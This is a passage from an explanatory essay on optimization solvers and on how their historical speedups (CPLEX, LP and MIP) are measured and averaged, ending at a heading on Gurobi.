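# Optimization solver speedups and the measurement of algorithmic progress

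## What solvers do and how a speedup is split between software and hardware

An optimization solver is a program that takes a planning problem, written as formulas, and finds the best plan that satisfies every constraint. Airlines, railways, electricity companies and sports leagues buy them. Commercial solvers come out in numbered releases (CPLEX since 1988, Gurobi since 2009), so anyone with two releases that still run can time both on the same computer. Few kinds of software can be tested this cleanly over so many years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated how quickly the training of neural networks was becoming more efficient and compared this with progress in older fields. Of the related fields Hernandez and Brown knew of, solvers had the most measured progress for the period.

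Published solver speedups reach factors of thousands and, in some accounts, more than a million. Readers need a few facts about how solvers work, and some arithmetic that is simple but easy to get wrong, to judge how far to trust these figures.

### A workshop's week

A workshop makes cabinets and desks. A cabinet earns $500 and takes 6 hours of machine time and one sheet of oak; a desk earns $400 and takes 4 hours and two sheets. The week offers 24 machine hours and 6 sheets. With x cabinets and y desks, the workshop has to

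maximize 500x + 400y
subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

This is a linear program (LP) because every formula in it is a weighted sum, with no x² and no x times y. The best plan is 3 cabinets and 1.5 desks, for $2,100, but the workshop can't sell half a desk. Rounding up to two desks would break the machine-hour limit, and rounding down to one lowers the total to $1,900. The best plan in whole numbers is 4 cabinets and no desks, for $2,000. An LP in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer program (MIP). Most practical planning problems are MIPs because they involve yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a depot. An instance is one problem together with its data, like this workshop's week, and a test set is a collection of instances for comparing solvers.

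On a graph, the workshop's possible plans fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). If an LP like this one has a best plan, at least one corner is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better corner, stopping when no neighbouring corner is better. Here it would go from $0 to $2,000 to $2,100 and stop, since the next corner is worth only $1,200. On contrived problems the number of steps can grow exponentially with problem size, but in practice it seldom does.

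Barrier methods, also called interior-point methods, move through the inside of the region and approach the boundary only as they near the answer. They take few steps, but each one requires solving a large system of linear equations. A further stage, called crossover, then moves the result to an exact corner. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), most commercial solvers include two variants of simplex and at least one barrier method, and some switch between them several times in one run.

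To solve a MIP, the solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting LP, called the relaxation. In the workshop, the relaxation gives 3 cabinets and 1.5 desks, earning $2,100, so no whole-number plan can earn more than that. Any whole-number plan has either at most one desk or at least two, so the solver treats these cases as two separate LPs. With two or more desks, the best plan is 2 cabinets and 2 desks, for $1,800. Both numbers are whole, so that branch is closed. With at most one desk, the best is 3⅓ cabinets and one desk, worth about $2,067, so the solver splits again. The best plan with three cabinets or fewer earns $1,900, and the best with four or more earns $2,000. No open branch could earn more, so the $2,000 plan is optimal. This procedure is called branch-and-bound, and here it took five LPs, or nodes. Each new LP differs from its parent by a single constraint,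 so the dual simplex method can start from the parent's answer and usually needs only a few steps. Barrier methods cannot easily reuse an old answer, which is why Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, calls them generally impractical within branch-and-bound.

Cutting planes can make much of the tree unnecessary. Adding one eighth of the machine-hour constraint to one quarter of the oak constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y is a whole number, it is at most 4. This new constraint excludes the plan of 3 cabinets and 1.5 desks but no whole-number plan. When the relaxation is solved again with this constraint, the best corner is 4 cabinets and no desks, so no branching is needed. Modern solvers add many such cuts and branch on what is left, a method called branch-and-cut.

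Before doing any of this, a solver runs presolve, which shrinks the problem. If the workshop also had a rule against making more than ten cabinets a week, presolve would delete that rule, because the machine hours already limit cabinets to four.

### Why one MIP takes milliseconds and another never ends

A three-variable example in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) shows that presolve can determine whether a solver finishes at all. The problem is to maximize x + y + z, where 2x + 2y ≤ 1, z = 0, and x and y are integers that can be arbitrarily negative. The optimum is 0, but the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1/2. Branching on x does not lower that bound, because y can always move the other way to compensate, so branch-and-bound runs forever. Presolve solves the problem by dividing the constraint by two and rounding down to x + y ≤ 0. Bixby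 had encountered the same difficulty in a customer's model with only 51 variables, on which a solver processed 32 million nodes in 1.4 days without improving either its best solution or its bound.

Problem size is thus a poor guide to difficulty. LPs are tractable in theory, because some algorithms solve them in time that grows only polynomially with problem size. MIPs are NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Fifty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a quadrillion combinations, and solving time depends largely on how many of them the solver can rule out in bulk with bounds and cuts. The LPs inside the tree can also be slow to solve. In another of Bixby's examples, a schedule-generation model, the first relaxation took 18 hours, and after 92 days and 1,710 nodes the solver still could not show that its best plan was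 within 3 percent of the optimum.

Which instances are hard also depends on the solver. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University, who has run public solver comparisons since the 1990s, collected some awkward cases in 2010, and his *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019) reprints the times. On one instance, Gurobi finished in 232 seconds, while CPLEX had not finished after 50,000 seconds. On another, CPLEX finished in 147 seconds, while Gurobi was still running after 60,000.

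The same solver can take very different amounts of time on equivalent versions of one model. Branch-and-cut makes thousands of choices between nearly equal candidates, and breaking an early tie differently leads to a different search tree. Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe an experiment that shuffled the rows and columns of 67 models a hundred times each, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The slowest run took 915 times as long as the fastest for the most sensitive model, and 1.29 times as long for the least sensitive. A speedup on a single MIP instance may therefore be mostly luck, so measuring the contribution of software requires a large test set.

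### Dividing the credit

A speedup is the old running time divided by the new one. To find out how much of it comes from software, run the old and new programs on one machine. To find out how much comes from hardware, run one program on an old and a new machine. Suppose someone does all of this for a single instance:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 s | 100 s |
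| New software | 50 s | 1 s |

The total gain, from the top left to the bottom right, is a factor of 1,000. If the software changes first, it contributes a factor of 20 and the new machine then contributes 50. If the machine changes first, it contributes 10 and the new software then contributes 100. Both calculations are correct, but on a logarithmic scale software accounts for 43 percent of the gain in the first case and 67 percent in the second.

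The new software gains five times as much from the new machine as the old software does, and this interaction cannot be credited to software or hardware alone. Multiplying the software gain on the old machine by the hardware gain with the old software gives 20 × 10 = 200, which leaves out the factor of five. Multiplying the software gain on the new machine by the hardware gain with the new software gives 100 × 50 = 5,000, which counts it twice. Taking the geometric mean of the two measurements of each gain gives about 45 for software and 22 for hardware, whose product is the actual total of 1,000. This is a reasonable convention, but no further experiment could show that it is the right one.

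In real tests the bottom-left cell is nearly always empty. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that old programs often run on new computers, but today's 64-bit, parallel programs will not start on the 32-bit machines of 2001. Experimenters therefore time both the old and new programs on a modern machine and call the result a machine-independent speedup. In the example, this gives a speedup of 100 and attributes the whole interaction to software.

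Such interactions have ordinary causes. A 32-bit program cannot use more than 4 gigabytes of memory, even on a machine that has more. An old single-threaded program gains nothing from extra processor cores, while barrier methods split their work among cores well. New software can also gain less than old software from new hardware. Koch and colleagues observe that most modern MIP techniques aim to make the search tree smaller, while new processors mostly offer more cores, which help most when the tree is large. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, are a smaller complication. Bixby recompiled the old CPLEX releases for his test machines, so old and new versions both benefited from a modern compiler. Koch and colleagues ran the vendors' original binaries, so compiler progress counted towards the new software, though they judged its effect small.

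The speedup from hardware also varies, both with the instance and with how busy the machine is. Koch and colleagues timed CPLEX's simplex code for network problems, which had apparently not changed in twenty years. The code took the same number of iterations on an 870 MHz Pentium III as on a recent desktop processor, so the difference in running time came entirely from the hardware. The newer machine was about 20 times faster on average. Lecture slides of the same title by Koch, Berthold and colleagues give the individual times, with speedups from 16 to 39 depending on the instance. The speedup halved when other work kept the newer machine's remaining cores busy.

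*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares all four combinations of old and new software and hardware for a neighbouring problem. SAT solvers decide whether yes-or-no variables can take values that make a logical formula true. The paper tested solvers from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, using 200 instances with a limit of 900 seconds each. The best old solver on each computer solved 73 instances on the old one and 93 on the new one. For the newer solvers, the corresponding figures were 106 and 195. The newer computer therefore added 20 solved instances with old solvers and 89 with new ones. These are counts of solved instances, not speedups, and another test set might well give a different balance, but the difference between the two gains is too large to put down to noise.

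Bixby ended his 2015 talk with a similar comparison, concluding that current software on a 1991 machine would solve a MIP about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a current machine. This corresponds to comparing the 50-second and 100-second entries in the small table above. The software speedups he reported came from runs on modern machines, so the factor of 400 presumably assumes that they would have been as large on a 1991 computer. The SAT experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

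### Three averages, three speedups

Single instances are too erratic to carry a conclusion. Among nine that Koch and colleagues picked out, the combined gain from software and hardware ran from 33 to 43,725. So someone has to average, and the choice of average can matter more than the software does. Take three instances on one machine:

| Instance | Old software | New software | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
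| A | 2 s | 0.02 s | 100 |
| B | 100 s | 10 s | 10 |
| C | 10,000 s | 5,000 s | 2 |

The old software takes 10,102 seconds for all three and the new software takes 5,010, so the ratio of total times is 2.0. The mean of the three ratios is 37.3. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 12.6.

For a company that runs exactly these instances every night, the ratio of totals is the right figure, but it depends almost entirely on C. The mean of ratios has a worse defect, because it changes with which time is the denominator. Averaging the old times divided by the new gives a speedup of 37.3, while averaging the new times as fractions of the old implies a speedup of only 4.9. The geometric mean gives 12.6 either way, and Lodi and Tramontani recommend it over the arithmetic mean because it limits the influence of outliers. But it gives A the same weight as C, although the only change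 on A was that a two-second wait became imperceptible.

The usual remedy is to add a constant to every time before multiplying. For running times c₁ to c_N and a shift s, the shifted geometric mean is

((c₁ + s) × (c₂ + s) × … × (c_N + s))^(1/N) − s.

Mittelmann gives 10 seconds as the typical shift, chosen to keep very small times from skewing the result. With that shift, the old software averages 226 seconds on the three instances and the new software averages 90, a speedup of 2.5. With a shift of one second, which Lodi and Tramontani use, the speedup is 3.9. The speedups of 12.6, 3.9 and 2.5 all come from the same old and new software, so two published speedups are comparable only if they use the same shift.

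### What a time limit hides

Some runs would take too long to finish, so every large test sets a time limit and stops any run that reaches it. Bixby allowed 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. Testers usually record the limit as the time for a stopped run. With a one-hour limit, both programs would be recorded at 3,600 seconds on instance C above, and a real speedup of 2 would be measured as 1. The error can be far larger on harder instances. If the old software would need ten years and the new software one minute, the true speedup is above five million, but a one-hour limit yields a measured speedup of 60 and a one-day limit yields 1,440.

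When the old program hits the time limit and the new one finishes, the recorded ratio is only a lower bound on the speedup, and it rises with the limit. Hernandez and Brown note that the solver speedups they cite are therefore conservative but sensitive to the limit, since weak early solvers hit it more often and so look better than they were. In tests by Koch and colleagues, the same solvers on the same instances differed by a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Some benchmarks count every unfinished run as ten times the limit. The resulting ratio is no longer a lower bound, and an author can make it as large as desired.

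Dropping unfinished instances can make a very limited solver look the fastest. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, describe a hypothetical solver that only checks whether setting every variable to zero is a valid answer, on instances where any valid answer will do. No other solver could be faster on the instances it solves. Counting solved instances avoids this problem, but the count still depends on the time limit and the test set.

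The number of instances a solver finishes depends less on the time limit than one might expect, because MIP instances tend to be either easy or far out of reach, with few in between. A solver from 1998 had finished 41 of its 59 test instances within an hour each. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch ran it on a machine about 30 times faster, with the same limit, and it solved about five more. Running an unchanged program on a machine 30 times faster is roughly equivalent to making the limit 30 times longer, so most of the instances it had failed on would have taken more than a day on the old machine. A benchmark would record 3,600 seconds for each of them, which bears almost no relation to the time they needed.

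## 1988–2004: Linear programming and the 43,000-fold claim

In the mid-1980s most people who knew LP software thought it was close to finished. Programmers had written the big mainframe codes largely in assembly language, tuned to one machine. Bixby, who co-founded the company behind CPLEX in 1988, recalls that the algorithms in those codes had hardly changed since the early 1970s. A test of the first personal-computer codes seemed to confirm the belief. Sharda and Somarajan ran several of them on an IBM PC against IBM's mainframe code, MPSX/370, on 16 LPs with at most about 1,000 constraints. LINDO, the best of the PC codes, solved 14 and took on average 166 times as long as MPSX. By Bixby's estimate the mainframe was about 15 times faster than the PC, so MPSX was still about 11 times faster than LINDO after adjusting for hardware.

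Users had a lower opinion of the mature codes. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, reports that two German mathematicians, Martin Grötschel and Olaf Holland, complained that even IBM's code struggled with some of their LPs. These had roughly 1,500 constraints and 2,500 variables and took almost three hours when they could be solved at all. A United Airlines model for assigning aircraft to flights, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, was harder still. In 1987 an early version of CPLEX ran on it for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a valid plan.

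### What overturned the belief

Leonid Khachiyan had proved in 1979 that LPs can be solved in polynomial time, but his method was too slow to use. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method had a much better bound on running time and also worked in practice. AT&T built it into a system called KORBX, which largely failed as a product. Other researchers made more progress by noticing that Karmarkar's method was related to an older technique, the logarithmic barrier. Barrier methods stay inside the feasible region by adding to the objective a penalty that becomes infinite at the region's edge, and the solver shrinks the penalty step by step. The leading barrier code at the time was OB1, which Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David Shanno made generally available around 1991. It solved the United model in 1,200 seconds, and the Cray employee who reported this advised Bixby to give up on simplex.

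Bixby tried the dual instead. Every LP has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. For the workshop with 24 machine hours and 6 sheets of oak, the dual is to set a value on each hour and each sheet so that the total value of the supplies is as low as possible, while the inputs of a cabinet are worth at least $500 and those of a desk at least $400. The solution is $75 an hour and $50 a sheet, for a total of $2,100, which equals the profit of the best plan.

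The dual simplex method, which Carlton Lemke proposed in 1954, uses this relation. Primal simplex, Dantzig's original method, moves between valid plans and raises their profit. Dual simplex starts from a plan that breaks at least one limit but earns at least as much as any valid plan, then moves toward a valid one. In the workshop it could start from six cabinets, which would earn $3,000 and use exactly the available oak but need 36 machine hours, more than the workshop has. One step then leads to 3 cabinets and 1.5 desks. Until about 1990, codes used the dual method almost only inside branch-and-bound.

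The United model was highly degenerate, meaning that many corners coincide and primal simplex can take many steps without improving the solution. Bixby guessed that the dual would have less of this problem. He also gave the dual method a better rule for choosing steps, called steepest edge, which compares gains per unit of distance. With CPLEX 3.0 on one workstation, primal simplex took 27,765 seconds and the barrier method took 1,400. Dual simplex took 2,440 seconds with the traditional rule and 273 with steepest edge.

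Better linear algebra also made each simplex step faster. A step solves systems of equations with one equation per constraint. In a large practical model, a variable usually appears in only a handful of constraints, so almost all the coefficients in these systems are zero, and newer codes were much better at skipping the zeros.

### The averages: 3,300 and 1,600

*Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Bixby and Rothberg, 2003) explains how Bixby measured the result. No single test could cover the whole period, so he combined several. For the largest, he collected 680 real LPs, ran two methods on each with a limit of four days per LP, and took the geometric mean of the 680 ratios. The final figure is therefore presumably a chained speedup, the product of the speedups for shorter periods. From 1988 to 2002, algorithms became 2,360 times faster and machines 800 times faster, for a combined speedup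 of about 1.9 million.

Bixby updated the numbers in 2004. The version he published in 2012 gives a speedup of 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from machines over sixteen years, or 5,280,000 times combined. (The printed table lists the machine speedup as 2,000, but the total matches only 1,600.) With that combined speedup, an LP that took two months to solve in 1988 would have taken about a second in 2004. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 52 percent of the gain and machines for 48 percent.

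The machine factor depends on the algorithm. Lustig's 2003 talk *Progress in Linear and Integer Programming and Emergence of Constraint Programming*, which uses some of Bixby's material, gives factors of 800 for simplex methods and 13,000 for barrier methods. The gap is probably because barrier methods spend most of their time factorizing large matrices, which suits modern processors. The 1988 CPLEX was a simplex code, so 800 is the right number to multiply by 2,360. Using 13,000 would count the interaction between software and hardware twice. But some of the 2,360 must then come from barrier methods making better use of new machines, and that gain would have been much smaller on a 1988 computer.

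The choice of years also makes the annual rate look higher. Bixby's 2022 slides report no significant algorithmic improvement in LP between 2004 and about 2015, then a roughly threefold gain for simplex methods on large models. A 3,300-fold improvement over the 16 years to 2004 is 66 percent a year, but only 35 percent if spread over the 27 years to 2015.

### The fastest of three

For the modern side of the comparison, Bixby ran primal simplex, dual simplex and a barrier method with crossover on every model and kept the fastest of the three times. The 1988 side had only primal simplex. He acknowledges that "one can argue whether this is a legitimate approach".

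In the 2003 comparison, the best of the three methods was on average 7.5 times faster than primal simplex alone, while dual simplex was only 2.6 times faster. Most of the remaining speedup comes from choosing the method separately for each model. A later edition of the slides, Bixby's *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, reports that dual simplex was on average only 6 percent faster than the barrier method on models with at least 50,000 constraints. Two methods with nearly equal averages can still differ tenfold on a particular model, and the best-of-three rule always uses the faster one.

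Dividing 2,360 by 7.5 gives a speedup of about 315 for primal simplex alone, well below the factor of 800 from machines. A user who always chose dual simplex would have gained a factor of about 820, roughly the same as from machines. These figures are rough, since the averages may not all come from the same models. But they show that in Bixby's data, LP software clearly improved more than hardware only if we count the new algorithms and assume the user always picks the fastest one.

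Counting the new algorithms seems fair to me as a description of progress, because they were real inventions that customers could buy.

 Always picking the right one is harder. It takes either foresight or three processors, each running one method until the first finishes.

### Thirty days on a Pentium

The 43,000-fold figure comes from a single model, which Bixby used as an example in the same slides. It is a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002, in Houston, he started the original 1988 CPLEX on it, on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The slides log the run against his travels: 8 days in Berlin, 15 in Dagstuhl, 19 in Amsterdam, 23 back in Houston. It finished after 29.8 days. Newer versions solved the same model on the same kind of machine:

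| CPLEX version | Running time | Speedup over 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 8.0 (2002) | 86.7 seconds | 29,700 |
| February 2003, later 9.0 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

29.8 days is 2,574,720 seconds, and dividing by 59.1 seconds gives about 43,565, consistent with the 43,000-fold claim. This measurement is cleaner than the averages because every run finished and no results had to be chained together. Under the four-day limit of the 680-model test, the 1988 run would have counted as four days, and the speedup would have been about 5,800. The speedup also depends on the final release chosen, and is a third lower with CPLEX 8.0, the release on sale when the test began.

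In his 2015 talk, Bixby said these times came from Dantzig's primal simplex, which he said is now rarely the fastest of the three algorithms. The 43,500-fold speedup must therefore have come from improvements around the basic method, such as presolve, the choice of steps, the handling of degeneracy and the linear algebra, rather than from taking the best of the three.

### How 29.8 days became 82 years

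In December 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, published *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of US federal computing research. A box titled "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law" gives an example credited to Grötschel, by then a professor at the Zuse Institute in Berlin. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years.) According to the box, a benchmark production-planning model "would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988" with the computers and algorithms of the day, and took about a minute in 2003. This was a speedup by a factor of about 43 million, with a factor of 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from algorithms. The box also gives a factor of 30,000 for MIP solvers.

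The 82-year running time appears to be calculated from a measured software factor and an assumed hardware factor, since a run that began in 1988 could not have finished yet. The number follows from Bixby's test if the computers of 1988 were 1,000 times slower than the Pentium, because 29.8 days times 1,000 is 29,800 days, or 81.6 years. Likewise, 43,000 times 1,000 is 43 million. The type of model, the year 2003 and the one-minute running time also match Bixby's slides. Grötschel certainly used Bixby's data. *Future perspectives of optimization* (Grötschel 2014) gives the factors of 3,300 and 1,600 with the credit "Courtesy Bob Bixby".

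The total gain depends on the assumed machine speedup, which Bixby himself put at 800 in 2003 and 1,600 in 2004. The old computer would have needed 65 years with the first factor and about 131 with the second, so the gain could as easily be 35 million or 70 million. A 1988 workstation also probably could not have attempted the model. Such machines typically had between 4 and 16 megabytes of memory, and storing one eight-byte number per variable takes almost 13 megabytes.

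More seriously, the box compares the speedup on an exceptional model with an ordinary hardware gain. In Bixby's averages for 1988 to 2004, the software speedup is about twice the hardware speedup, but in the box it is 43 times as large. Readers who saw only the box, including some of the AI forecasters who later repeated it, got a far more lopsided comparison than Bixby's tests support.

### Why large models gain more

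The production-planning model's speedup was 13 times Bixby's average for the whole period, and the gap is wider for the later years. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bixby and co-workers that found a geometric mean speedup of 2.3 between 1997 and 2001 over 677 instances, and of more than 20 for models with more than 500,000 constraints. The production-planning model, which has slightly fewer constraints than that, became 62 times faster between the 1997 and 2002 versions.

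Lustig's talk shows the effect of size within one family of models. The Patient Distribution System (PDS) models plan military airlifts, and each larger version covers more time periods, so the structure stays the same while the LP grows. CPLEX 1.0 used primal simplex and CPLEX 8.0 used dual simplex:

| Time periods | Constraints | CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | CPLEX 8.0 (2002) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
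| 2 | 2,953 | 0.4 s | 0.1 s | 4 |
| 10 | 16,558 | 208.9 s | 2.6 s | 80 |
| 30 | 49,944 | 15,892 s | 39.1 s | 406 |
| 50 | 83,060 | 122,196 s | 114.6 s | 1,066 |
| 70 | 114,944 | 335,292 s | 197.8 s | 1,695 |

From 30 to 70 periods, the PDS model becomes 2.3 times larger, the old code's running time 21 times longer and the new code's 5 times longer. The old code's time therefore grew roughly with the 3.6th power of model size and the new code's with the square, both faster than the quadratic and linear growth that Lustig's caption describes. Because the exponents differ, the speedup rises with model size. Extending the PDS trend to 401,640 constraints would give a speedup of about 14,000. This is only a rough guide, since the production-planning model belongs to a different family, but it suggests that size explains much of the 43,500-fold speedup.

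The exponents differ because simplex's running time is the number of steps times the time per step, and both increase with model size. A better rule for choosing steps saves more steps when many are needed, and skipping zeros saves more time when the systems of equations are large and consist mostly of zeros. Barrier methods also help large models because the number of steps they need barely increases with size. These improvements can't save much on small models, where reading the data and setting up the problem take up a good part of the time.

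An average speedup for LP software therefore depends on the size of the test models. The 82 models Bixby and Rothberg list from their collection have between 16,000 and 10.8 million constraints. The same software would have shown a much smaller gain on LPs the size of those Sharda and Somarajan used in the 1980s.

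## 1991–2015: Mixed-integer solvers compared version by version

A MIP solver spends most of its time solving LPs, one for each node of the search tree, so the better LP codes of the early 1990s made MIP solvers faster too. According to Bixby, the MIP algorithms in commercial codes stayed largely those of the 1970s until the late 1990s, and the codes sped up only because machines and LP methods did. In late 2007 he tested twelve CPLEX releases, starting with the first that could solve MIPs, to measure how much the software had improved.

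### Twelve releases on identical machines

The test models came from a library of real problems that had grown over almost twenty years with contributions from companies and universities. According to his 2015 slides, Bixby started with 2,791 MIPs and removed 559 easy ones, 348 duplicates and 22 with very hard LPs, which left 1,852. (The subtraction gives 1,862, and his 2012 article has 1,892. Two other accounts of CPLEX tests also give 1,852, so the discrepancies are probably errors.) He recompiled the releases, from CPLEX 1.2 of 1991 to CPLEX 11.0 of 2007, for a bank of identical machines and ran each one on every model with default settings and a limit of 30,000 seconds. The roughly 22,000 runs could have taken a single machine up to 21 years.

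Bixby compared each release only with the one before it. For each pair, he kept the models that at least one of the two releases had solved and counted any unfinished run as 30,000 seconds. He divided the older release's time on each model by the newer one's and took the geometric mean of these ratios. By this measure, CPLEX 2.1 was about 3.1 times faster than CPLEX 1.2. Twelve releases give eleven such factors, and their product, the chained speedup, was 29,530. The 2012 article rounds this to "over 29,000".

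Over sixteen years, that is a gain of 90 percent a year from software alone. Two steps were much larger than the rest. CPLEX 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than 2.1, and CPLEX 6.5 was more than 10 times faster than 6.0. Together with the first step, a 3.1-fold speedup, they multiply to a factor of about 170. The other eight steps average a factor of 1.9 each, though version 6.0 was hardly faster than its predecessor.

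### Thirty years of theory in one release

Bixby attributes the 5.5-fold speedup in 1994 to the dual simplex method reaching maturity. Branch-and-bound uses the dual method at every node after the first, so a better dual code speeds up nearly the whole search. Because this was an LP advance, the LP factor of 3,300 and the MIP factor of 29,000 overlap, and multiplying them would count the advance twice.

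The step to version 6.5, in 1998, drew on ideas up to forty years old. Ralph Gomory devised a cutting-plane algorithm in 1957, and Manfred Padberg, Václav Chvátal and Egon Balas extended the theory in the 1970s. Crowder, Johnson and Padberg modified IBM's MPSX/370 to use such methods in 1983, and Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with SCICONIC, another leading commercial code, in 1987. Both teams solved real problems that had looked intractable for branch-and-bound, but the codes on sale did not change. Researchers who had one hard kind of problem to solve wrote their own branch-and-cut programs around a commercial LP code. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch recall that most people thought general cuts such as Gomory's were useless in practice until Balas and co-workers revived them in the 1990s.

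For CPLEX 6.5, Bixby's team went through this backlog systematically, which he called mining the literature. The generation of solvers that began with CPLEX 6.5 had nine families of cuts and twelve heuristics for finding a good solution at the first node, and it tightened the limits on variables at every later node.

One small idea on Bixby's list of new features shows why the effect could be so large. Suppose a depot can serve ten customers, each of whom takes at most one truckload, and a variable y is 1 if the depot opens and 0 if not. A modeller may use a single constraint requiring the total number of truckloads to be at most 10y. If only one customer orders a truckload, the relaxation can set y to 0.1 and include only a tenth of the cost of opening the depot. The solver can replace this constraint with ten, one per customer, each requiring that customer's truckloads to be at most y.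 The valid whole-number plans stay the same, but a single truckload now forces y to 1, and the solver no longer needs to branch on this depot.

A production and shipping schedule in the same slides shows the combined effect. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, needed 489,870 nodes and 3,466 seconds to solve a simplified version with some decisions already fixed. CPLEX 11.0 added 215 cuts, 60 of the depot kind, and solved it in 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. The two times may come from different machines, but a faster machine would not explain the roughly 40,000-fold drop in nodes. CPLEX 11.0 also solved the original model, with nothing fixed, in 100 seconds and found a plan that was 20 percent better.

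Bixby regards 1998 as arguably the first year in which a solver with default settings could handle a significant fraction of real, non-trivial MIPs. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch, whose Berlin institute had written many of the specialized programs, agree that from then on such programs had trouble beating the general solvers.

### The same end points, 435 times apart

Andrea Lodi, then at the University of Bologna, compared CPLEX 1.2 with CPLEX 11.0 without testing the releases in between. Koch and colleagues report his results. CPLEX 11.0 was 67.9 times faster in the geometric mean over 1,734 models. Within 30,000 seconds, CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0 percent of 1,852 models and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1 percent.

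Bixby's and Lodi's comparisons thus have the same first and last releases, the same time limit and, judging by the counts, nearly the same models, yet the chained speedup is 435 times the direct one. Over sixteen years, the direct speedup of 67.9 works out to 30 percent a year, compared with 90 percent for the chained speedup.

The mere act of multiplying steps cannot cause this. Take one model and write t₁, t₂ and so on for the times that the tester records for successive releases, with the limit standing in for unfinished runs. Then

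(t₁/t₂) × (t₂/t₃) × … × (t₁₁/t₁₂) = t₁/t₁₂.

The intermediate times all cancel, and they also cancel in geometric means if every mean covers the same models. In Bixby's test, the list of models changed from step to step because he dropped those that neither of the two versions being compared had solved. These changes must account for nearly the whole gap.

A small example shows the effect. The time limit is 10,000 seconds, and three versions of a solver would need these times if nobody stopped them:

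| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | True speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10 s | 100 |
| Problem 2 | 500,000 s | 50,000 s | 5,000 s | 100 |

In a direct comparison, version 3 is 100 times as fast as version 1 on problem 1. On problem 2, the recorded times are 10,000 seconds for version 1 and 5,000 for version 3, a ratio of 2. The geometric mean of the two ratios is about 14.

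The chained calculation starts by comparing versions 1 and 2. Neither solves problem 2, so that problem is left out and the speedup is 10. Between versions 2 and 3 the ratios are 10 and 2, with a geometric mean of about 4.5, so the chained speedup is about 45. Both methods underestimate the true speedup of 100, but the chained one comes closer, because leaving out problem 2 in the first step amounts to assuming, correctly in this example, that it improved as much as problem 1.

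Now suppose that problem 2 takes 500,000 seconds on all three versions. It drops out of every comparison, so both methods give a speedup of 100, but the true geometric mean of 100 and 1 is 10. A tester who kept problem 2 in the direct comparison and recorded 10,000 seconds for both versions would get the right answer of 10, but only because its solve time did not change.

Lodi's average seems to include models that neither release solved. CPLEX 11.0 solved about 1,243 of the 1,852 models and CPLEX 1.2 about 278. Even if the two releases had solved entirely different models, neither would have solved more than 200 of the 1,734, and the number is probably nearer 500. Each of these counted in the average as a ratio of 1. Without those roughly 500 models, the direct speedup would be about 360.

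The rest of the gap comes mainly from the early steps. When Bixby compared CPLEX 1.2 with 2.1, only a few hundred models counted, and he used their speedup to represent all models. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Lodi's total gain, measured in logarithms, gives a speedup of 67.9 when averaged over 1,734 models and 29,500 when averaged over about 710. Bixby's rule would count about 710 models per step on average, since the number of solved models rose from 278 to 1,243 over the period. The two figures are probably different summaries of largely the same runs.

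### What the 29,000 estimates

The chained figure could not have come from a direct test. With a limit of 30,000 seconds, a direct speedup of 29,000 would require CPLEX 1.2 to fail on practically every model and CPLEX 11.0 to solve practically every one in about a second. Bixby calls the figure "projected". It multiplies speedups from different years, measured on different groups of models, and no one group necessarily had all of them.

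Whether the projection is too high or too low depends on the models that could not be solved within the time limit at each step. Suppose a model would take 500,000 seconds on five releases in a row and the sixth solves it in 100. Bixby's average omits the model for the five releases without progress, because it was not on the list. The sixth release counts as a speedup of 300 instead of the true 5,000, because the older release's run is cut off at 30,000 seconds. Omitting the releases without progress raises the chained speedup, while the cutoff lowers it. Finding out which effect is larger would require running CPLEX 1.2 for months or years on each such model, and a third of the models were still unsolved in 2007.

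The releases may also have suited this library better than they suited MIPs in general. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010), which introduced the fifth edition of a public collection of MIPs, describes a set of 1,852 models as internal to the makers of CPLEX. It also warns that codes tend to become tuned to models that people already know how to solve. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the test. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch wanted CPLEX 5.0 to rerun an old experiment of their own, but IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, would not release even the compiled program because of the legal work involved.

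The share of models solved avoids most of these difficulties, since it needs no average and no guess about unfinished runs. The rise from 278 to 1,243 solved models on the same machines is very large, given how few more instances a 1998 solver could solve on a machine 30 times faster. But the share can't be converted into a speedup, which is what people who write about progress usually want.

### The chain passes to Gurobi

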